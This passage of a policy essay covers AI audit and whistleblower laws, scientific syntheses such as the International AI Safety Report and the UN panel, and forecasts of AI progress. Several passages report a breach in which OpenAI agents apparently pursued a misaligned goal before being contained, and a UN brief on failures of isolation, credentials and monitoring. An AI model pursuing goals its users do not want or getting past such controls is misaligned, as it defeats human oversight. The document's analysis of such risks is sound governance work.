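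Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 instead offers a legal incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit is relevant to the case but does not settle it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, after a delay to let the new industry grow, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under a law called SB 315, Tam reports in *United States*, a legal overview. These are compliance audits, so the auditor checks whether the company met its obligations. A company whose framework calls for only one weak test could run that test, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. To find the danger, someone has to test the model or judge the framework itself.

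One way to make developers disclose evidence is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and ask questions as problems arose. By comparison, the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on OpenAI's premises, after the breach had occurred.

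The value of these promises depends on their terms. If a company can stop an evaluator from publishing, or remove them after a critical report, the evaluator is closer to a consultant than an inspector. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to share the views of the people around them, and rotating them would reduce that risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports nationwide, but Tam notes that none has become law.

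Voluntary promises may still have some legal effect. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making them and to check that the promises match what they tell regulators. In California, a large developer that falsely claimed to follow the accord's controls might violate SB 53, which forbids false statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk. That rule could make cautious companies promise less.

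### Protecting researchers and whistleblowers

Outside researchers can find problems that a company's staff and paid auditors miss, because there are thousands of them, with different backgrounds and expertise. But testing a model's safeguards often requires trying to break them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action.

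In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test AI models for flaws in good faith. Cybersecurity researchers already have similar protections. A safe harbour needs rules of conduct, such as warning the developer before publishing a flaw, so that it doesn't protect criminals who claim to be doing research. Researchers may also have to warn other developers, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. SB 53 contains no safe harbour.

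Employees can disclose things that no outside test would reveal, such as a decision to skip a test. Bommasani and colleagues point out that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, although a company may break its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to comply with their published frameworks. Breaking the framework is therefore a violation, and the law protects covered employees who report violations to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

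*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues had asked whether to include contractors, which would bring in more witnesses but require companies to set up more reporting channels. A narrow definition is a particular problem in AI because an engineer with no formal safety role may be the first to see a model misbehave.

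### When it pays not to look

A duty to disclose bad news can discourage a company from looking for it. Suppose each thorough test has a 20% chance of finding a problem that the company must disclose. If a company runs n independent tests, the chance that it finds at least one problem is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

If one test has a 20% chance of finding a problem in a dangerous model, ten independent tests have an 89% chance of finding at least one. A careful company that runs many tests is therefore much more likely to have bad news to report than a careless one with an equally dangerous model. If customers, journalists or officials treat each report as a mark against the company, they reward the company that tested less.

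SB 53 leaves developers some room to avoid finding evidence of risk. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes few assessments has little to send. The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it. A company can also defend a false statement by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This helps companies that made honest mistakes, but may also help some that did not look very hard. But each framework must explain how the company assesses these risks, and the company can't quietly drop a test it has promised to run.

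Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by making it safer for people to report honestly. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and some reporting systems offer limited immunity from punishment. This works best when companies and regulators want to prevent the same events, such as plane crashes. It may work less well when a report could delay a profitable product.

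Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers could be exempt from some compulsory incident reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. That would reward testing, but officials could miss the incidents they most need to hear about, those the tests failed to predict.

The report that California published in November 2026 proposes a more direct solution, in which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. If every developer had to run the same minimum set of tests, none could gain an advantage by running fewer. Officials would have to keep revising that set, because a test that reveals a danger in one year's models may be useless for the next year's.

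## How research findings are combined for governments

Disclosure laws give officials more documents, but the documents rarely support a single conclusion. An official who asks whether AI could help a beginner make a biological weapon may find a laboratory trial with a very wide margin of error, a test in which a model outscored most virologists, and a company's summary of its own risk assessment. These sources measure different things, and some describe models that developers have since replaced.

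The research literature alone is too large for a government team to read. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Officials therefore rely on syntheses, in which experts read the research and report what it shows as a whole.

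### What a good synthesis does

A synthesis starts with a search for evidence. Reviewers should decide what counts as evidence before they see the results, or they may collect only the studies that support their view.

They then weigh the studies, because a simple count would give a small, noisy trial as much influence as a large one. When studies measure the same thing, statisticians often weight each result by its precision:

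combined estimate = Σ(x/SE²) / Σ(1/SE²)

Here x is a study's result and SE is its standard error. Suppose a small trial finds that AI raises beginners' success rate by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 10, and a larger trial finds a rise of 5 points, with a standard error of 5. The weights are 1/100 and 1/25, so the larger trial counts four times as much. The combined estimate is (0.2 + 0.2)/0.05, or 8 points, while a simple average would give 12.5. The combined standard error is √(1/0.05), or about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points.

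This formula assumes that the trials estimate the same effect and that their errors are independent. AI studies often use different models, tasks and participants, so authors have to rely more on judgement. They should state how confident they are, describe where experts disagree and mark the questions that nobody has answered. Officials also need to know whether "there is no evidence of harm" means that researchers looked and found none or that nobody looked.

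### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The best-known synthesis of research on AI risk is the International AI Safety Report. It began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, the UK led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it. An interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came first. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026. Carnegie argues from experience with climate change that countries need a shared scientific picture before they can act together.

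A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under its chair, Bengio. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. More than 100 experts contributed in all.

The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept. A government's nominee can therefore object to a finding but can't remove it. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. Because governments don't have to approve the document, the process is quick and protected from political bargaining, but they are also less committed to the result. China nominated a panel member, but the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, did not.

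The report makes no specific policy recommendations. For example, it can describe how well a safeguard works, but it does not recommend that governments require it. Countries with very different politics can use the same findings, though their officials still have to decide what to do.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and uses evidence published before December 2025. Shorter updates between editions cover some later developments.

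### How the report separates known from uncertain

The treatment of jobs shows how the authors grade their claims:

| Claim about AI and jobs | How Bengio and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|
| Overall employment has not changed | Early evidence shows no effect |
| Demand for early-career workers has fallen in some occupations, such as writing | Some signs |
| AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | Likely |
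| New jobs will make up for lost ones | Economists disagree |

An official could reasonably start tracking how many young people employers hire, because there is already some sign of a problem. But basing a budget on either side's forecast of total employment would be a mistake.

According to the United Nations panel's July report, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that national institutions affect the outcome. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the studies used different methods or covered different workers.

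### What the climate panel does differently

People who design syntheses of AI research often look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses authors for their expertise while balancing regions, sexes and disciplines. The authors discuss disagreements repeatedly instead of voting on them.

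Governments have much more power over the IPCC's text than over the International AI Safety Report. They edit the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, although the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Bommasani explains that countries are not supposed to reopen the summary's content in later climate negotiations. The slow approval process therefore gives countries an agreed starting point.

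The IPCC also uses fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. It rates confidence on a separate scale, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

Giving words like "likely" a fixed numerical meaning can change a decision. Suppose a £60 million precaution would prevent a £100 million loss that experts call "likely". An official who takes "likely" to mean 55% expects the precaution to save £55 million and rejects it, while one who takes it to mean 90% expects it to save £90 million and accepts it. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, so officials using its definition would both expect to save at least £66 million and accept the precaution.

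The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without attaching numbers to them. This is defensible, because AI researchers often lack the long records and tested physical models that climate scientists have, and a number might make a guess look like a measurement. But the words still express a guess, and each reader attaches a different number to it.

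AI researchers cannot copy the timetable of the IPCC, which publishes a full assessment about every five years. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months, the slower of the rates reported by the UN panel on AI, it would grow about 380-fold between assessments.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, following a commitment countries made the year before. It has a mandate to publish an annual report and briefs on particular topics. Like the IPCC, it aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

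The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and include two Americans and two Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

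The panel wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers a wider range of subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including education, farming and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly. It leaves out military uses of AI because the resolution that created the panel forbids it to study them.

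The report also lists questions the panel cannot yet answer with confidence. One is whether governance measures work. The panel counted over 40 types, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that people rarely measure their effects. Knowing this helps officials who are about to copy another country's rule.

The line between informing and recommending is not always clear. For example, the panel describes a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists as a promising option. The suggestion is mild, but the UN created the panel, and the forum would give the UN a role.

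On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief distinguishes AI systems that make mistakes from those that competently pursue a goal their users do not want. Better planning ability in AI systems would reduce the first problem but could worsen the second. The brief also identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, and argues for several layers of safeguards.

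According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The three bodies now compare as follows:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing experts | Nominate the advisory panel | Appoint all members through the General Assembly | Nominate candidates |
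| Final say over the text | The writing team and its chair | The members, by broad consensus | Governments approve the summary, and scientists can veto changes |
| Time between full reports | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | About five years |

### A proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani distinguishes synthesizing research from building consensus. A synthesis describes what researchers have found and where they already agree. Building consensus requires someone to bring researchers together and help them settle their disagreements. Bommasani argues that nobody was doing this for AI policy and that NeurIPS should.

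He gives two examples of questions that need settling. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but researchers have not agreed which methods qualify. Laws also use thresholds of training computation to define which models they cover. Some researchers defend these thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with other measures.

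More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and Bommasani thinks the conference's reputation would make policymakers take its conclusions seriously. He proposes three trials that would take few resources. A standing group of researchers could work on policy questions all year. The conference could invite papers that survey experts or examine why studies conflict. It could also hold debates, and survey researchers before and after to see whether their views had moved closer together.

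Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that his examples depend on technical expertise. They depend on it only partly, because scientists can estimate how well a threshold identifies dangerous models, but lawmakers have to decide how many harmless models it is acceptable to burden.

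Others think AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with opposing views can still agree on how to measure something. For instance, experts who disagree about the danger of open models largely accept that the right question is how much risk those models add to what already exists.

AI companies are a harder problem, because they help fund NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend and lead it. Bommasani would manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers. Those rules can keep someone from judging a colleague's work, but they would do little when many of the participants work for companies that a threshold would affect.

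Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN created its panel. The panel now seeks broad agreement among its members, so the gap he described is smaller, though 40 people cannot represent the field the way NeurIPS might. He also warned that parallel efforts could fragment a consensus. His own plan could now have that effect, since the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities are both active.

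### When findings age before officials read them

Several results from 2026 have made parts of the February edition of the International AI Safety Report out of date. The Hugging Face breach, for example, made the report's statement about fully autonomous cyberattacks obsolete. The report also found that, in experiments, AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing. By June, persuasion trials supported by AISI had shown such content to be more persuasive than human experts.

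The breach involving OpenAI's agents weakens the report's February judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but does not refute it. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. However, the report defines loss of control as having no clear way to regain it, and OpenAI did contain its agents.

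A synthesis can still be broadly right after its details go out of date. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that Bengio, meeting with ministers and officials on 20 February, named agents that run for long periods with access to credentials and the internet as a key emerging risk. The breach occurred less than five months later.

Short updates are the main remedy for delay. The UN panel published its brief about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, far sooner than an annual report could have covered it. But publishing sooner leaves fewer studies to weigh. The panel expressed concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, but independent researchers had not yet examined what part training played in the breach.

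### When consensus hides a minority view

Critics of the IPCC have argued that its search for agreement leads it to play down extreme outcomes, because experts agree more easily on what is likely than on how bad things could get. Bommasani notes that AI experts, too, disagree most about extreme risks.

Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other puts it at 50%. The median is 1% and the average is 5.9%, but an official given only these figures can't tell that one expert thinks disaster is as likely as not. That expert may be wrong, or may have noticed something the others missed, so the official needs to know the reasons for the estimates as well as the combined number.

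Ressa told reporters that the UN panel had deliberately been cautious, including a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. This protects the panel's credibility but could exclude a well-supported warning that only some members accept. However, its mandate requires the panel to document disagreements as well as agreement. The IPCC likewise describes alternative interpretations and attaches dissenting comments, and the International AI Safety Report includes the OECD's contrasting scenarios.

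Giving every minority view equal space would mislead officials too. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that some panel members criticised apocalyptic language from people in the industry when the panel presented its brief in September. Bengio wanted to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. A synthesis that labels its claims this way can include an alarming possibility without presenting it as a finding.

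### Who writes a synthesis, and what they read

The people who choose the authors can influence the conclusions. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent of each other. Besides sharing a chair, they have contributors in common, since at least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, worked on an edition of the report. The panel also cites the report when it describes the evidence dilemma. Bommasani, who calls the report the best synthesis available for AI policy, helped write it.

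AI companies also take part. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on the 2026 report, and a Google DeepMind executive sits on the UN panel. Excluding company employees would remove people who know the systems well.

Including people who disagree is a partial safeguard. The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology. They can challenge the draft, but the writers decide what to do with their comments.

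The authors also rely on work that has not been peer reviewed. Bommasani explains that they judge each source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods, limitations and opposing views. These criteria leave them a lot of discretion, and a paper can have a large impact because its claim is exciting.

Waiting for peer review would make findings even more out of date. METR published its research on time horizons in March 2025, and the UN panel cites a peer-reviewed version dated 2026. A synthesis that excluded the first version would have missed one of the most widely used measures of AI progress for much of a year. Peer review also would not have caught every error, since METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake only in March 2026.

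Public health researchers work more systematically, using a scale called GRADE to rate the quality of evidence before they base policy on it. A similar scale for AI could rate a company's unverified claim about its own model lower than a result that outsiders had reproduced, whether or not either had appeared in a journal.

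## Forecasts of AI progress and how far they can be trusted

Syntheses mostly describe what AI systems can already do. Officials drafting a law or building up an agency also need some idea of what the systems will do by the time that work is finished. They depend on forecasts for this, but in 2026 well-informed forecasters gave dates for the automation of office work that were decades apart.

### Four ways to make a forecast

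The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend, which means measuring how fast something has grown and assuming that whatever made it grow will last. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data on time horizons (the length of task that models complete at a given success rate) from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It could not usefully fit an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because small differences in the early data would put the ceiling at very different heights. A good fit to past data therefore does not rule out a plateau.

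A second method is to ask experts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Relying on surveys like this means assuming that people who build AI can also predict it, which is a different skill.

Others pool the forecasts of many people, as the website Metaculus does, in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. How well this works depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes:

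error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years and their errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts is typically wrong by about 3 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 years, and asking 100 people instead of ten hardly helps. AI forecasters share a lot of evidence, so their errors are likely to be correlated. For example, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople have circulated METR's chart of time horizons.

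The fourth method is to model what causes progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple example. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wanted to know when AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, the company reaches that point at U times, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, then

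months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. METR's follow-up trial with programmers implied a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low. Setting u to 1.2 would move the date to May 2029. The group's full model adds a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research and better AI therefore arrives sooner.

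### From a twelve-hour task to a month's work

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Basis | Date for a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | January 2027 |
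| Four months | The fast end of the United Nations panel's range | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | February 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain. If the true figure in February was 6 hours, each date would move back by one doubling time, or 3 to 6.5 months.

The rate depends partly on which tasks METR uses. On its first set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this fell to 89 days on the larger set, mainly because estimates for some older models went down and those for recent ones went up. Over 3.8 doublings, that change brings the forecast forward by 11 weeks.

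Some evidence also suggests that the doublings are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the models behind the fast trend since 2024 were progressing through this easier range, so 89 days may be too short a doubling time for longer tasks.

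### What the sum leaves out

The dates are later for an 80% success rate. In May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take another 5.8 doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would happen in October 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in April 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in June 2029 if it doubles every 196 days.

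Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on how their staff use AI. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the OpenAI figure doubled every four months from October 2026, it would not reach 167 hours until late 2029.

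Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave at least a threefold gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. This slower growth would matter more than the size of the gap, because steady doubling would soon close even a large one.

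The calculation also assumes that the inputs to AI keep growing. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. If progress depended only on computing power, and that growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, each doubling of task length would take twice as long. The date based on a four-month doubling time would then slip from May 2027 to August 2028. Better training methods could offset some of this delay, while a shortage of useful training data could lengthen it.

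### Why the dates differ so much

These are some of the best-known forecasts:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
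| The same panel's superforecasters | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI | All authors think 2027 likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, assembles a model car and does well on tests of knowledge and coding | 2031 | None |
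| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without disruption |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 | The same |

Forecasts depend on how the question defines what is being forecast. The last two rows come from one survey and describe nearly the same achievement, yet the medians are 69 years apart. Some of the researchers may have thought about a particular job and the obstacles to automating it when asked about occupations, but not when asked about tasks. Whatever the reason, an official who quotes only one of these dates is giving a figure that partly reflects the question's wording.

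Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), as defined in the first row, arrives before 2100 as 80%. The median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Multiplying the two probabilities suggests a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. The same experts gave 2065 as the date for a 75% chance under the same condition, so the overall probability would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The dates are also for when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

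In November 2025, the institute corrected a misleading description of one of its own forecasts after readers pointed out the problem. It had asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Panel members could all expect 23% of the panel to choose an outcome without any of them giving that outcome a 23% chance.

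But definitions don't explain most of the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is in some ways stricter than the panel's. The panel's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only 25%, even assuming it arrives this century. The panel answered about six months earlier, before some important evidence came out, but the two groups also disagree about how the world works.

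People disagree even when they use the same definition and model. In August 2026, three AI Futures authors forecast when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

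Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, across all the questions the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had answered by late 2025. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so finding the best expert would not give a government a precise date.

### How forecasts have turned out

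One way to grade forecasters is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and what happened:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / n

Here p is the probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose three people forecast three events, of which the first two happen:

| Forecaster | Event 1 (happened) | Event 2 (happened) | Event 3 (did not) | Brier score |
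|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0.07 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Carl | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0.27 |

Carl was exactly right twice, but his confident mistake left him with a worse score than Ben, who said 50% every time. Forecasters also need to be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050.

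The short-range forecasts that can be checked have often been too cautious about test results. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already concluded from benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

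Even people who expected fast progress have been surprised. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The group now thinks METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, implies a speedup of about 1.7 times. If that is correct, a 4% forecast would have a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

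The record of *AI 2027* is more mixed. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's own review in August 2026 found that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. By November the project thought that AI's contribution to research was about five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI completes reliably are less than one-hundredth as long as the scenario predicted.

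These grades can all be roughly right because they measure different things. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast test scores would rise, while people who relied on those scores seem to have overestimated how much real work AI would do on its own. An official who corrects only the first mistake, by making every forecast date earlier, may make the second one worse.

### The case for acceleration

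METR's investigation is the strongest outside evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

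The estimate relies mainly on an index that Anthropic calculates from many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has since risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. That would mean AI made the index rise about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure that surprised the AI Futures Project.

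Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about whether AI caused the faster progress, which is the most important step in the argument. The estimated increase in speed ranged from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on METR's assumptions about how difficult the test questions were.

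Another problem is that nobody knows whether a point on such an index always represents the same amount of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale, a model's score could rise twice as fast there without its ability improving twice as fast.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Their simpler methods mostly forecast fully automated AI research between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. But the model had given that estimate a very low probability, so the model may be a poor guide to what happens next. Several of the methods start from the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods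 suggests.

### The case for slower progress

Naam's main objection is that forecasters measure AI on tasks that a computer can score. Developers also train models on such tasks, because they can automatically reward a model when its code runs or its proof is correct. Progress on these tests should carry over to AI research if research mostly requires this kind of work, but AI may improve at research much more slowly if success there depends on choosing which experiment to run.

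METR's latest results give Naam some support. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented tests that included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and a model can still speed up research a great deal if people supply the judgement. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI this way, as an assistant.

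The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models do not reason reliably in unfamiliar situations, and that more data and computing power will not fix this. The results on judgement are consistent with his view, but the rise in test scores is harder to reconcile with it, unless those tests measure something other than reasoning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, expects slower growth for a different reason. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so developers could scale it up quickly. Once it takes up a large share of the total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Hobbs and colleagues expected this limit to slow its growth by 2026. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles over the next 12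 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion.

Spending may also explain some of the acceleration. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public report.

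There is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at work a computer can check. The claim that it will automate all AI research in 2027 is much less well supported, because models would need to become good at judgement soon, and there is little public evidence that they will. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes rapid progress seriously but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That estimate seems easier to defend than treating full automation in 2027 as the expected outcome or ruling it out.

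### What a planner can use

Ranges are more useful than medians. In August, the three AI Futures forecasters agreed closely on the earliest plausible dates, with 10% estimates between January and June 2027, but their 90% estimates were 40 years apart. Someone preparing emergency defences can therefore learn more from these forecasts than someone planning pensions or university places. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

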